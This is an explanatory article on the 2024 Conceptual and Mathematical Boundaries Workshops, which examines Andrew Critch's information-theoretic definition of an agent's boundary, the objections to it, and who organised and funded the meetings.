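# The 2024 Boundaries Workshops: Alignment Theorists and Active Inference Researchers on Defining an Agent's Boundary

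## What are agent boundaries, and why connect them with AI safety?

The Conceptual Boundaries Workshop (Austin, Texas, 10 to 12 February 2024) and the Mathematical Boundaries Workshop (Berkeley, California, April 2024) were small research meetings about how to mathematically define the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The organisers hoped that such a definition would let people require AI systems to respect the boundaries of humans and of other things worth protecting. The meetings brought together alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, and researchers from active inference (a theory of how organisms perceive and act), artificial life and applied category theory (which uses a mathematics of composition to describe systems of interacting parts).

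An agent here is roughly anything that takes in information, acts, and keeps itself going, so the word covers a cell as well as a person. Chris Lakin's *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety* (2023), the main organiser's call for applications, gives three examples of boundaries and ties each to a kind of survival. A bacterium has a membrane that shields its internal processes from outside influence, and it lives only while the membrane holds. A nation defends its borders and stays sovereign only while nobody invades it. A person filters the information that enters and leaves their mind, and keeps their mental integrity only while they can hold off manipulation.

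The third example shows that a boundary need not be a physical surface. Andrew Critch, the alignment theorist whose 2022 series of posts started this line of work, also counts a digital firewall and the lasting separation of two social groups as boundaries (Lakin, 2023, *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*). In all these cases, most influence between inside and outside has to pass through something in the middle.

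### From boundaries to a safety rule

The argument begins with the observation that stabbing a cat, overthrowing a government and brainwashing a prisoner are all harms that require getting past a boundary. Lakin's *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) breaks the stabbing into three conditions: there was a sword, it collided with the cat, and the cat's skin was too weak to stop it. If any one of these conditions were missing, the cat would be unharmed.

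Lakin's opening examples all show that an intact boundary is necessary for an agent's safety, as a bacterium cannot live without an intact membrane. A safety rule also needs the converse, that an agent with an intact boundary is safe, but a bacterium with a perfect membrane can still starve. In *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024), Lakin hedges this converse, writing that an agent whose membrane is preserved "largely stays safe". Not every breach is a serious harm either, and preventing those that destroy a boundary matters more. *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* (2024) distinguishes actions that destroy a boundary, such as injecting someone with poison or burning their house down, from actions that cross it but leave it standing, such as injecting them with harmless saline or stealing from their house.

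Boundaries may be easier to specify than preferences. Much alignment research tries to get AI systems to learn what people want and pursue it, which is hard because wants change, conflict and are mostly hidden. Respecting a bacterium's boundary only requires leaving its membrane alone, not a theory of what bacteria prefer. In a passage that Lakin quotes in the call for applications, Critch makes the general claim that boundaries are "more fundamental than preferences" and not just one more thing that people happen to prefer.

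His reason is that different observers can agree on where a boundary lies. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, argues that boundaries can be described in terms of causation and mutual information (how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another), and that parties with little else in common are more likely to agree on norms stated in those terms than on anyone's particular tastes. He calls this part speculation, though he thinks some version of it could be proved as a theorem. David "davidad" Dalrymple, whose Open Agency Architecture is a plan for checking AI systems against formal safety specifications, likes boundaries for a related reason. In a comment that Lakin reproduces, he calls defending the boundaries of existing sentient beings "nowhere near as ambitious or idiosyncratic" a target as human values.

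Defining boundaries probably still requires some reference to preferences. One comment under Lakin's post on formalizing safety points out that cells often let viruses in, much as they let in nutrients. Infection seems to violate the cell's boundary while feeding does not, but the commenter could not explain the difference without referring to what the cell would prefer. A reader of the dialogue between Lakin and Dalrymple (2024), *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, raised similar problems for humans, asking when a fetus gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much ethanol one may feed a person before it counts as a violation. Laws and customs answer such questions differently in different places, so defining at least some boundaries seems to require a choice as well as a measurement.

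If both steps hold, people could require an AI system not to breach boundaries, and could check whether it complies, without first solving the problem of human values. According to Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), Lakin disagreed with one option Dalrymple had in mind, which was to give an AI system the task of minimising boundary violations among its citizens. The remedies Lakin lists in *Protecting agent boundaries* tend to make potential victims harder to breach, through faster vaccines, stronger encryption and AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages. The idea is already fairly concrete for computing infrastructure, where cryptography can ensure that only the processes that need a piece of memory hold the keys to it. Physical defence is less promising. A commenter objected that any shield fails above some impact energy, and that people have used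 nearly every defensive weapon to attack.

### What the rule leaves out

Lakin and Dalrymple both said before the first workshop that protecting boundaries would not cover all of safety. In their dialogue, Lakin proposed that designers would also have to specify some things that no boundary obviously contains, such as "clean water" and "clean air", plus a short list of other requirements. Dalrymple agreed. Elsewhere, Lakin says the whole project is about bare minimum safety, because an agent with an intact boundary keeps control of its inside but may still get nothing it wants from the outside world.

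How much falls outside becomes clearer from a set of test cases that a commenter put to Lakin's post and that Dalrymple answered one by one. His test for a breach compares two models of the same situation. In one, influence reaches the person only through the normal channels, such as the senses; in the other, influence may also jump straight across the boundary. An action breaches the boundary if it causes the first model to predict worse, relative to the second, than it would have done otherwise. On that test he judged the cases as follows:

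- Distracting someone by talking is probably no breach, because ordinary speech arrives through a channel that the model already includes. A sound loud enough to cause damage would be one.
- Destroying all of someone's food sources without touching them is almost surely no breach.
- Withholding a cure from a dying person is definitely no breach, since failing to help is not an intervention.
- Enclosing a house in concrete with the owner inside probably is a breach, because the model assumes that people can walk out to the nearby streets.
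- Showing someone an advertisement that steers them into a bad trade might be one. Dalrymple called this a weak point of the concept and wanted further criteria for psychological harm, including persuasion by superhuman systems.

The second verdict is the bigger problem, because people do die of starvation. A commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries* added that one could wipe out humanity by blocking the sun without touching anyone. Lakin replied that blocking the sun might count as a violation, and that destroying the food probably violates the farmer's boundary, if not the customer's. That reply helps only if boundaries include property, and then the definition has to cover a good part of the law. Dalrymple's own answer was to add a few positive goals, such as water, sustenance and a breathable atmosphere. The safety of his scheme then also depends on that list, and leaving something out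 could be fatal.

A more sceptical commenter on the same post thought the problem had no solution. If the boundary is narrow, the commenter argued, there will be easily stated ways to torture or destroy the agent without piercing it. If it includes everything the agent depends on, agents' boundaries will overlap so much that people breach one another's all day, and some notion of implied consent will have to determine which breaches are acceptable. This argument is meant to apply to every possible definition, but the commenter didn't prove that it does, as another reader noted. The complaint that Lakin had argued about membranes in the abstract without committing to one definition was fair, though, and it is a decent reason to hold a workshop on definitions.

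Some breaches are good. A surgeon cuts through a patient's skin to remove a tumour, and an AI system that prevented all breaches would stop the operation. Dalrymple used this example to explain why a ban on breaches needs rules for exceptions such as consent.

### Two research traditions

The alignment theorists at the workshops came mostly from agent foundations, the branch of alignment theory that looks for mathematical definitions of agency, goals and an agent's place in its world. Classical models of rational choice put the agent outside the world it acts on, like the player of a video game. Embedded agency is the study of what changes when the agent is part of the world it reasons about, made of the same material and with no predefined boundary. Scott Garrabrant's formalism of Cartesian frames starts from the set of all possible worlds and describes an agent as one way of dividing what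 determines the world into the agent's choices and the environment's. Neither determines which splits correspond to real agents, but an account of boundaries might.

Active inference comes from neuroscience, chiefly from the work of Karl Friston. An organism, on this theory, has a model of what its senses are likely to register, and it keeps surprise low either by revising the model or by acting so that the world fits it. Surprise has an exact meaning here: for a sensory observation $o$ it is $-\ln p(o)$, which is large when the model makes $o$ improbable. Calculating it directly would mean summing over every hidden cause $s$ that could have produced the observation. The theory therefore works with variational free energy,

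$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big] - \ln p(o),$$

where $q(s)$ is the organism's current guess about the causes and the first term measures how far that guess lies from the correct inference. The first term is never negative, so $F$ is never smaller than surprise, and pushing $F$ down keeps a lid on surprise too. The free-energy principle is the more general claim that any system that persists behaves as if it minimised this quantity. For a fish, dry land is a surprising place to be, and fish that stay in surprising places do not last.

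The principle needs some way to say what is inside the system and what is outside, and the Markov blanket does that job. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it statistically independent of those outside. Take three variables: the temperature of a person's surroundings ($E$), of their skin ($B$), and of their core ($V$). Surroundings and core are correlated, since cold weather eventually cools the body. But if all the heat passes through the skin, then anyone who already knows the skin temperature learns nothing more about the core from a weather report:

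$$P(V \mid B, E) = P(V \mid B).$$

The skin is then a Markov blanket between the other two. If a hot needle pierces the skin, heat reaches the core by a route that the skin temperature does not capture, and the equation fails. Lakin's post uses the same picture of agent, skin and environment, with no arrow directly between agent and environment, and proposes to measure a breach by how much information passes directly between them anyway. Critch's definition also divides the blanket into a part for perception and a part for action.

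Alignment theorists therefore had an obvious reason to talk to active inference researchers. After finishing his second draft, Critch came across a 2022 textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, and found in it a decomposition nearly identical to his own, called a Markov blanket, with communities as well as organisms as examples. He found the convergence encouraging, but thought the active inference version was mistaken in important ways. In his view, many organisms settle for good enough and do not minimise anything, and organisms can strike bargains that save energy for other goals, which a theory of energy minimisation misses. He also thought living things persist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers, and that low surprise is at best a side effect. He found Friston's own papers "somewhat inscrutable" on what counts as a decision or an action. A few days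 of discussion in person might settle these disagreements, or at least clarify them.

The benefits for active inference researchers are more a matter of inference. Scholars in and around their field were already debating whether a Markov blanket is a real boundary in nature or only a convenient feature of a model. Writing a safety rule about boundaries requires an answer, because an AI system must find a boundary before it can respect it. Alignment theory also raised the question of which boundaries anyone ought to respect, which the free-energy principle does not answer because it describes tumours and patients alike.

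### "Boundary" or "membrane"

Critch proposed both words in the first post of his series, where he said a boundary could also be called a membrane in a generalised sense. He considered "membranes" for the series title but kept "boundaries" because he liked its association with social norms. He generally wrote about living systems, where Lakin writes about agents, to include cases like a country whose government is at odds with itself.

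The association with social norms bothered Lakin. *"Membranes" is better terminology than "boundaries" alone* (2023), which he co-wrote, reports that newcomers kept misunderstanding the word and that Lakin himself lost a month to the confusion. Someone who says "you yelled at me and that crosses my boundaries" is stating a rule about how others should treat them, which is close to a preference, and the concept was supposed to avoid relying on preferences. "Boundary" can also mean an inert line on a map, whereas a bacterium's membrane or a defended frontier exists because something maintains it. Lakin and his co-author admitted that "membrane" has the opposite fault, since it hardly suggests anything non-physical.

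Critch replied in the comments that the overlap was deliberate. He thought LessWrong's readers paid too little attention to how often social norms concern when and how to cross a boundary, and he hoped the word would make them notice. When it caused confusion, he used "membrane", "information barrier" or "causal separation" instead. The two also disagreed slightly about the concept. Lakin held that a real boundary maintains itself, so he could not see where the boundary was in one of Critch's examples, work/life balance. Lakin continued to write "boundaries/membranes", and both workshops had "Boundaries" in their names.

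## How did Andrew Critch define a boundary mathematically, and does the definition work?

The workshops started from *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, where Critch defines a boundary as an "approximate directed (dynamic) Markov blanket". A Markov blanket, like the skin in the example above, is a layer that makes the inside and outside independent once its state is known. "Approximate" means that the definition allows some leakage and measures it. "Directed" means that influence enters through one part of the boundary and leaves through another. "Dynamic" means that the separation has to hold from each moment to the next.

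### Splitting the world into four parts

Critch treats the history of the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$ in which each state depends on the past only through the state just before it. A state here is not a summary, since it contains every detail of the world at that time. He splits the state at time $t$ into four variables:

- $V_t$, the viscera: the inside of the living system.
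- $A_t$, the active boundary: the features of the boundary that the viscera mostly control, which one can read as the system's actions.
- $P_t$, the passive boundary: the features of the boundary that the environment mostly controls, which one can read as its perceptions.
- $E_t$, the environment: everything else.

The four variables must cover the whole world without overlap, so anyone who knew all four could reconstruct $W_t$. They need not be regions of space. For a person, the viscera would include the brain and other organs, the passive boundary would include the state of the eardrums and retinas, and the active boundary would include the position of the hands and the tension of the vocal cords.

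The definition then restricts which variables can directly affect which from one time step to the next. The environment can directly affect only itself and the passive boundary. The viscera can directly affect only themselves and the active boundary. The two parts of the boundary can affect everything. Hearing a shout obeys the rule because the sound moves the listener's eardrum at one step and changes their brain at a later one. A needle that goes straight into a vein breaks the rule because it bypasses the boundary.

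Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leak with conditional mutual information. $\mathrm{Mut}(X;Y\mid Z)$ is how much someone who already knows $Z$ would still learn about $X$ by finding out $Y$. The two measures are

$$\mathrm{Infil}(\phi) = \mathop{\mathrm{Agg}}_{t\ge 0}\ \mathrm{Mut}_{W^\omega\sim\phi}\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big),$$

$$\mathrm{Exfil}(\phi) = \mathop{\mathrm{Agg}}_{t\ge 0}\ \mathrm{Mut}_{W^\omega\sim\phi}\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big).$$

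Here $\phi$ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, and $W^\omega$ is a history drawn from it. $\mathrm{Agg}$ is a function that combines the values at all time steps into one number, such as their average, discounted average or maximum.

Infiltration measures how much better an observer who knows the agent's current inside and boundary could predict its inside and actions one step later by also looking at the environment. If the prediction would improve, some influence is getting in without passing through the passive boundary. Exfiltration measures the same kind of influence in the other direction. When both are zero, Critch says there is a perfect information boundary.

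### A worked example

In this example, an agent's active and passive boundaries never change, so nothing can get in or out by the permitted route. Its inside is a single bit, equally likely to start as 0 or 1. The environment is also a single bit, which a fair coin toss sets at every step. The inside copies the environment with probability $e$ and otherwise stays the same. Because $A$ and $P$ are constant, infiltration per step simplifies to $\mathrm{Mut}(V_{t+1};E_t\mid V_t)$.

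Suppose the inside is now 0. It becomes 1 only if it copies the environment and the environment happens to be 1, which has probability $e/2$. The uncertainty about the next state is therefore $h(e/2)$ bits, where

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the binary entropy, which is 0 for a certain outcome and 1 for a fair coin. Now suppose the observer also sees the environment. Half the time it matches the inside, so copying would change nothing and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time the inside flips with probability $e$, and the uncertainty is $h(e)$. Subtracting the average remaining uncertainty gives

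$$\mathrm{Infil} = h(e/2)-\tfrac{1}{2}h(e).$$

Infiltration is 0 bits for $e=0$, about 0.05 for $e=0.1$, about 0.31 for $e=0.5$, and 1 for $e=1$, where the environment completely overwrites the inside at every step. Exfiltration is 0 for every $e$ because the coin toss does not depend on the inside.

The example also shows why Critch compares one step with the next. At any moment $V_t$ and $E_t$ are independent, even when $e=1$, because the inside holds a copy of the previous coin toss and the environment holds a new one. The equation from the skin example, $P(V\mid B,E)=P(V\mid B)$, therefore holds even while the environment repeatedly overwrites the inside. The equation can also fail when nothing has breached the boundary. Someone who saw a lake yesterday and now has their eyes shut still has information about the lake that their current senses don't provide. Critch's measure does not count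 this memory as infiltration, since the information is already in $V_t$.

The choice of $\mathrm{Agg}$ matters more than Critch's brief treatment suggests. If an agent has a perfect boundary for 999 steps and the environment overwrites its inside on the thousandth, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits per step, about a fiftieth of the average for the constant 10% leak. Under the maximum, the single overwrite counts as worse than the leak. A single breach can be fatal, so a safety rule that used the average would give too little weight to the most serious breaches.

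### Systems that keep themselves going

Besides a low leak, Critch's definition of a living system requires the boundary and viscera together to make decisions that preserve the boundary, the split into active and passive parts, and the decision-making itself. The definition is deliberately circular, and Critch compares it to a fixed-point condition.

Critch introduces a decision rule $r$, which takes the current viscera and boundary $(V_t,A_t,P_t)$ and gives probabilities for the next viscera and actions $(V_{t+1},A_{t+1})$. The rule doesn't take the environment as an input, so its predictions will be somewhat wrong whenever there is infiltration. Critch measures this with a description error, for which he suggests the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what really happens and what the rule predicts. With that choice, the smallest possible error at a given step equals the infiltration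 at that step. In the worked example with $e=0.1$, the best rule gives a 95% probability that the inside will stay the same, and its error is 0.05 bits.

The system survives, as a follower of $r$, for as long as $r$ describes it well. This requires that not too much gets in from outside, and that the system's own choices don't soon make $r$ a poor description. A mirror-image "situation rule" predicts the environment and the passive boundary without using the viscera, and Critch suggests that if this rule predicts well, the system can be said to have a niche.

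Critch uses the decision rule to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. He imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but the exchange respects Bailey's boundary if Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and itself leads Bailey to open up. The same idea could cover a patient who consents to surgery, and the February workshop discussed such cases as "boundary protocols".

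### Friston, Cartesian frames and Garrabrant's objections

Critch's diagram closely resembles the one in active inference. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, describes Friston's version as having no direct influence from internal states to sensors or from external states to actuators, which are two of the arrows Critch leaves out. Critch's doubts about minimisation carry over into his mathematics, where the description error measures how well the rule predicts the system, not how well the system decides. He built it from Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, which he found easier to apply to decisions. He concluded that active inference isn't quite right for expressing respect for boundaries as a moral precept.

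Critch describes his formalism as a lot like a Cartesian frame extended over time. He divides what Garrabrant calls the agent into viscera and boundary. He also compares boundaries with functional decision theory, in which an agent treats everything that runs the same decision procedure as itself. Critch thinks this theory still has to draw boundaries, but among algorithms instead of physical things.

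Garrabrant called the post his favourite thing on LessWrong in the past year. He had been thinking of boundaries as symmetric, since a layer that screens the inside from the outside also screens the outside from the inside. He already knew it was a mistake to think of them this way, but the post showed him how much it mattered. He objected, however, to the clean split into active and passive parts, because some features of a boundary seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Skin temperature, for example, depends on both the blood and the air.

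Critch replied that one could assign each feature to the side that controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant found this interesting but too approximate. He suggested letting the two parts overlap instead. The active part would be the smallest part that carries all information flowing from the viscera, and the passive part would be the smallest that carries all information flowing from the environment. The formulas above would then have to change, because they treat $A$ and $P$ as separate variables.

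### Can a blanket follow a grasshopper?

One LessWrong commenter imagined a model whose variables are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times. In it, a grasshopper might hop in either of two directions, depending on what it senses. Any fixed set of regions that covers the whole grasshopper whichever way it hops also includes empty air.

Abram Demski (2023) gives the general form of the argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* and credits it to Sam Eisenstat. He defines a Markov blanket as a set of nodes in a graph. One can draw it around something that sits still or moves predictably, but almost anything worth calling an agent changes direction in response to its surroundings. A model could instead include a node that stands for the agent wherever it goes, but then the blanket wouldn't help to find the agent, because whoever builds such a model has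 already found it.

John Wentworth, another alignment theorist, replied that this argument rules out only what he called structural Markov blankets, which are sets of nodes that cut a graph in two. A blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and outside independent, including one that depends on the state of the world in a complicated way. The temperature of the grasshopper's surface is one example. It remains well defined after the hop, and one can know it without knowing where the grasshopper is.

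Demski accepted the point and added a note that his argument had made an unnecessary assumption. Lakin then moved the criticism from his introductory post on Markov blankets to a comment, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, where he mentions that three other alignment researchers had told him they disagreed with it. Critch's definition already has some of the flexibility Wentworth wanted, because it defines the boundary as a function of the whole state of the world, and that function can pick out the grasshopper's surface wherever the grasshopper is.

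Wentworth agreed that the simplest setup doesn't specify where the agent is, and said he didn't have a full answer. Demski worried that arbitrary variables might lose the causal properties Critch needs, since "input" and "output" are claims about what causes what, and a complicated function of the world's state has no obvious place in a causal graph. One commenter proposed building a high-level causal model on top of the physical one, so that every intervention on the high-level variables corresponds to an intervention on the physics. This might well work, but someone would still have to find the right high-level variables. A defender of the free-energy principle suggested that the best model of a grasshopper treats it as an object with a position, an age and a level of hunger. Another reader asked how an AI system would locate those properties.

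### The choice of histories

Infiltration depends on $\phi$, the distribution over histories, and Critch's formulas can be applied to any $\phi$. Suppose that in the worked example $e=1$, so the inside always copies the environment, but the environment is always 0. Observing a constant provides no information, so infiltration is 0, and an agent with no protection appears to have a perfect boundary. If the environment is instead 1 on average once in a thousand steps, infiltration is about 0.01 bits, which is still less than the 0.05 bits for a 10% leak from a constantly changing environment. When $\phi$ contains only one history, every mutual information is 0, so every way of dividing up the world meets the definition.

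A LessWrong writer ran into this problem while applying the definition to Lenia, a continuous relative of Conway's Game of Life in which stable patterns glide across a grid. If $\phi$ covers only worlds containing a single glider, many arbitrary ways of dividing the world have low infiltration by accident. Adding bullets and other gliders removes many of these accidental boundaries, but someone has to decide which dangers to add. The writer concluded that boundaries should be defined by interventions. This means testing whether the environment controls the inside by changing the environment and seeing whether the inside changes, regardless of how often the environment changes that way by itself. In the example with a constant environment, flipping $E$ once would reveal the problem.

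The same writer gave the best reply Critch could make. Critch's $\phi$ is a distribution over complete histories of the real world, so it already includes whatever bullets the world contains, and if there is one correct distribution, there's nothing to choose. In his setup, a fixed transition function generates the histories from a starting distribution, which narrows the choice further. The reply is reasonable for biology, where the past is a decent guide to which threats a membrane faces.

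The past is probably a worse guide for AI safety, because a capable AI system might use forms of influence that have never been seen before. Tests by intervention could include these if someone thinks of them or has a good enough causal model to search for them.

### The clock

The definition also assumes a single clock for the whole world. Critch acknowledges that this leaves out relativity but doesn't think the omission makes the concept useless. He says something similar about the length of a time step, which he leaves for future work.

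The length of the step can change the answer, though. Suppose the environment is a fresh random bit at each step, the passive boundary copies the environment, and the inside copies the passive boundary. All influence goes through the permitted channel, and infiltration is 0. If we record the same system only at every second step, the bit travels from the environment through the passive boundary to the inside between one record and the next. The agent's earlier state contains no trace of the bit, so infiltration is 1 bit, the same as if the environment had overwritten the inside directly. Ordinary hearing would likewise count as a breach if the step were one second, because a sound can pass through the ear and affect the brain in less time than that.

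Choosing a very short time step avoids this error, but a cell, a person and a nation respond at very different speeds, and a single step has to suit all of them when they interact. Garrabrant objected to the linear picture of time for a more basic reason. He thinks that time, like a boundary, is mostly a matter of some things screening off others, so time shouldn't be a starting assumption in a theory of boundaries. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a later theory of agency, uses networks whose parts update asynchronously, and participants in the February workshop discussed other alternatives to a shared clock.

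### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

All these objections involve choices about how to model an agent, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that researchers can't avoid such choices by using Markov blankets. They distinguish two ideas that share the name. A Pearl blanket, after Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model. For any variable in a causal graph, it consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Scientists can use it to identify which variables they can ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary in the world that separates an organism from its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues object that researchers often use the mathematics of Pearl blankets to justify claims about Friston blankets.

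Their example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the same spinal neurons, which make the leg kick. If the brain's command is the internal state, its Pearl blanket includes the spinal neurons, which it affects, and the hammer, because the hammer also affects those neurons. Few people would call the hammer part of the patient's boundary. Treating the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because someone else could move the leg by kicking it, and that kick would then be part of the blanket.

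Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" is the usual evidence that blankets arise on their own. Particles with short-range forces settle into a blob, and the analysis identifies a layer of blanket particles around an inner group. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the analyst first chose the eight most densely connected nodes as the inside, and counted only the electrochemical interactions even though the particles also exert Newtonian forces on one another. According to a published reply, a general theory of agents shouldn't be expected to produce a single boundary, and relying on extra assumptions doesn't make the result arbitrary. That seems right, since a cell and the body it belongs to can both have real boundaries, but it means the mathematics alone doesn't determine which boundary a safety rule refers to.

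*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?* (Pearson, 2026) reports a more direct test. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals that react and diffuse, and under some conditions they form spots that grow, divide, compete and die. In about 96,000 observations of spots, Pearson measured the average concentration of one chemical in the spot's core and in a ring just outside the spot. He used the flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket.

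The mutual information between core and ring was 0.075 nats before conditioning (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Conditioning on a perfect blanket would have reduced it to zero, but conditioning on the flow raised it to 0.130 nats. Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. Once an observer knows this difference, learning one side's concentration helps them work out the other's. When he conditioned on the concentrations at the edge instead, the mutual information fell to 0.061 nats, about a fifth below its unconditioned value.

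The test doesn't refute Critch's definition, because it compares inside and outside at the same moment and uses averages in place of their full states. Pearson also notes that another way of dividing the full system might still work. The test does show that the result depends heavily on the choice of boundary variable, since two sensible descriptions of the same edge moved it in opposite directions.

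Pearson did find that a band of the surrounding field about as thick as a spot's radius screens the spots well. He adds that any field with short-range interactions would behave this way, so the result isn't evidence that the spots infer anything. Critch's measure has a similar problem. In a world made of small cells, each of which changes only in response to itself and its immediate neighbours, you could draw a cube anywhere, even in empty air, and wrap it in two layers of cells, with the inner layer labelled active and the outer layer passive. Influence from outside has to cross the outer layer and then the inner one, so infiltration and exfiltration are both exactly 0. Critch's requirement that the system make self-preserving decisions might exclude the cube, but only if the permitted decision rules are narrow enough, and he leaves that choice open. *A Matter of Time* likewise denies that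 having a Markov blanket is enough to make something an agent.

The cube also creates a problem for measuring harm. If someone outside it stabs a person inside with a sword, the sword passes through the outer layer, the inner layer and then the person, one step at a time, so infiltration stays at 0. The stabbing counts as infiltration only if the boundary is defined as the person's skin, wherever the skin is, because the sword then reaches the organs without any skin in between. An automatic search for divisions of the world with low infiltration could therefore find boundaries that show no infiltration even when the person inside is murdered.

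For a safety specification, this favours treating boundaries as Pearl blankets. Someone would have to write a model defining what counts as a person's skin, senses and actions, at what timescale, and against which kinds of interference, and other people could then inspect and dispute those choices. Dalrymple's plan already relies on a formal model of the world, which could include these definitions. The more ambitious hope was that an AI system could find the boundaries by measurement, including those of beings nobody had thought to list. That would require something closer to a Friston blanket and a reliable way to detect it, which Jeff Beck attempts in later work. Critch's formulas can measure leakage across a boundary once someone has specified it, but they don't yet provide a way to find the boundaries that matter.

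## Who organised, paid for and attended the workshops?

Chris Lakin had the idea for the February workshop and was its main organiser, with Evan Miyazono as co-organiser. Manuel Baltieri joined them in planning April's. Critch, who wrote the definition under discussion, did not organise either workshop. In a funding request on Manifund, a website where people post projects and donors choose which to support, Lakin (2023) gives his background as physics and event operations. A private donor was already paying him to do independent research on boundaries.

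Miyazono, who has a doctorate in applied physics from Caltech, had led metascience and special projects for six years at Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralised internet software. Dalrymple had been on his team there. Miyazono had just started an organisation, Atlas Computing, to put Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture into practice, and Dalrymple asked Lakin to plan the second workshop. Both meetings therefore had someone likely to use whatever definition they produced, which is unusual for such abstract work.

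### What happened in 2023

No workshop devoted to boundaries seems to have taken place in 2023, since Miyazono later called the two 2024 meetings the first and the second. The closest event that year was a working group at the Intelligent Cooperation Workshop, which the Foresight Institute held at the Internet Archive in San Francisco on 10 and 11 July. Foresight is a non-profit that supports science and technology too early-stage or interdisciplinary for most institutions. Sixty researchers, engineers and funders from cryptography, security and AI attended the workshop, according to *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* (Duettmann, Peterson and Miller, 2023).

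The group called its project "Formalising Boundaries Empirically". It wanted definitions that people could understand and machines could follow, and discussed getting them by finding Markov blankets from correlations or by describing boundaries well enough for people to recognise and respect them. The group considered applications in software, video games, computer security and biology, and suggested reinforcement learning with human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Participants at the event voted for the most promising projects and chose three others, on mapping arguments, personal AI assistants and preventing collusion between AI systems.

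Neither Foresight's report nor Foresight Institute's *Working Group 3*, the page for the recording, lists the group's members. Lakin and Miyazono were both at the event, where Miyazono gave a talk on the Open Agency Architecture, so they may well have been in the group. The only other person on the participant list who later went to Austin is Allison Duettmann, Foresight's president and one of the event's three chairs. Critch, Garrabrant and Dalrymple are not on the list. Some of the organisers and a future funder therefore probably took up the subject together at the July discussion, but it wasn't yet a meeting of the people who had developed the theory.

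Lakin spent much of the rest of the year making the subject easier to find. Besides the compilation and introductory posts, he gave a talk at Vision Weekend, Foresight's annual gathering. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, watched the talk and commented on Lakin's funding request that the idea was interesting but "very early stage". Chen gave $1,000, explaining that he was Lakin's friend and didn't want to fund too much of the project himself because of the conflict of interest.

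The date of the talk is slightly uncertain. Chen refers to Vision Weekend 2023, but Foresight's recording is titled *Conceptual Boundaries Workshop @ Vision Weekend US 2024*. Chen wrote that he had watched the talk only the week before, so a 2023 talk almost certainly happened. Either the recording's title has the wrong year or the recording is of a second talk.

Lakin published the call for applications on 27 November 2023, with a deadline of 22 December. Eight people had already confirmed, including both organisers, and he was looking for four to six more. He wanted applicants with experience in formal computer security, active inference, embedded agency, biological gap junctions (channels that connect neighbouring cells), or any other framework that separates agents from their environment. He mentioned possible follow-up workshops in mid-2024, either one larger general meeting or separate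 ones on subjects such as biology and computer security. The follow-up took place earlier, in April, and was about mathematics.

### Who paid

The three named backers of the February workshop were the Foresight Institute, Blake Borgeson (co-founder of the biotechnology company Recursion) and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI safety and other long-term risks. The fund gave $5,000, which was small by its standards. Its payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers 141 grants worth about $5.4 million, an average of about $38,000. Lakin's announcements don't include the amounts Foresight and Borgeson gave, so the total cost of the workshop is unknown. The workshop was fully funded by late November 2023, and Lakin was already looking for money for what would come afterwards.

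Lakin planned to pair "chefs" with "cooks". The chefs were people who had thought about boundaries for a long time, such as Dalrymple, Critch and Garrabrant. The cooks were people with the skills to carry out a project and enough free time to start one. At the workshop, the chefs would help choose research directions and think up empirical projects for the cooks to take on. Lakin worried that without money in place, the conversations would stop when the workshop ended. With a seed fund, a cook could start without waiting for a funder's decision. He suggested $40,000, enough to pay four cooks $10,000 each for one month.

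The plan addressed a real problem, since the people with the most ideas about boundaries already had their own research programmes. But the schedule was optimistic. A three-day meeting would have to produce projects ready for someone to start while the definition of a boundary was still in dispute, and one month would be short for anything beyond a first attempt.

On 13 January 2024, before the workshop began, Lakin wrote that the people he had invited all seemed to have research funding anyway, which removed most of the reason for the seed fund. He was now most interested in raising money for the second workshop, a larger, five-day event he planned to hold at Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. He asked for up to $93,392 but thought the cost would probably be closer to $75,000.

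The $40,000 arrived as a grant from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs a small grants programme through it. Lakin reported the grant on 9 February, the day before the Austin workshop opened. Alexander had announced that year's grants in a blog post, *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), where he also mentioned passing on several AI alignment applications because he couldn't fully evaluate them. Manifund handled most of the payments.

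It is harder to find out what the money was for. There are three descriptions of its purpose:

- An index page about people mentioned on the blog, *Chris Lakin*, has the wording "to support participants at the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop" and names both Lakin and Miyazono as recipients.
- The project's title in Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* is a seed fund for empirical AI safety projects after the workshop.
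- In the newsletter he sent during the April workshop, Lakin described the grant as being for "boundaries projects and workshops".

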